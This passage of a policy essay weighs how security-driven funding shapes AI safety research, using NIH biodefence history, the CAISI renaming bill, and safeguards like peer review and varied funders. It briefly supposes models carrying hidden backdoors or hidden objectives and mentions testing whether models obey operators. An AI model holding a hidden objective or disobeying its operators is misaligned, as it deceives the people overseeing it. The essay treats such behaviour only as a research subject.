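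Obernolte's bill would restore part of what CAISI lost by adding research on interpretability and on AI systems that do AI research. It would also rename the office from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reported. The new name suits the tests CAISI already does, but the added duties would matter more to safety researchers than the name.

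### Is drift a good reason to avoid supporters?

Security money can pay for methods that help with other problems. NIAID's research on salmonella more than tripled between 2000 and 2004, largely because of biodefence funding, and a smallpox vaccine that the government had helped develop protected people from mpox in 2022. Similarly, a method that finds a hidden backdoor in a Chinese model might help find a hidden objective in an American one. But a test of whether a model can describe how to make a pathogen reveals very little about whether it will obey its operators.

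Some drift in research priorities is also a legitimate democratic choice. Taxpayers had good reason to want more anthrax research after the attacks, and microbiologists had no special right to decide how much. The letter's signers also had a stake in the funding, since all of them had received NIH grants or helped to award them in the fields concerned, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*.

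A democratic choice can still be based on a mistaken view of the threat. When a *Washington Post* editorial accused the signers of misunderstanding the danger, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that intelligence officials had recently backed away from their earlier warnings.

Without supporters, a field has no public programme to distort. NIAID made a version of this argument when it said that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 without biodefence. The argument is convincing about money but less so about people, because good AI safety researchers are scarce. A well-funded programme for testing Chinese models could draw some of them away from work on control even if it took no money from that work.

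The history of the two AI institutes also weakens the original argument, because ministers changed the institutes' missions without pressure from a large organised constituency. Hardly anyone who cared about research on bias could punish those ministers politically for dropping it. Supporters with varied interests might have slowed the change, whereas a single powerful patron could redirect the whole office.

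### Safeguards

Peer review, in which other scientists judge proposals, protects the quality of research better than the choice of topic. Reviewers can reject a bad proposal on anthrax, but they can't fund a good one on tuberculosis if the call for proposals excludes that topic. Peer review also depends on officials respecting the result. In *Written Testimony*, Ginexi (2026) warned a House committee that a proposed White House rule would let political appointees end NIH grants at any time without cause. CAISI does most of its work with its own staff, so reviewing grants would hardly affect it, but an outside panel could check its methods and publish the results.

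Letting researchers choose their own topics probably does more to limit drift, since Hegde and Sampat found no clear effect of lobbying on projects that scientists proposed themselves. Congress could reserve half the budget of any new NSF safety programme for such proposals, but in the AI Forge programme the agencies chose the research challenges.

Having several funders gives research some protection if those funders answer to different people. NSF, DARPA and CAISI have different missions, but the same White House oversees them all. A foreign government is more independent. Britain still lists alignment and control among its research topics, and its Alignment Project pays researchers in other countries, so work on these topics could continue even if every American agency dropped it.

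Philanthropists can fund research on questions that no government wants to ask, such as whether a model its own officials use discriminates against some citizens. But philanthropists have preferences too. Coefficient Giving is mainly interested in catastrophic risks. In October 2025 ten other foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, jobs and other parts of life. Private money can also keep experts working on a neglected subject until a government wants their help again.
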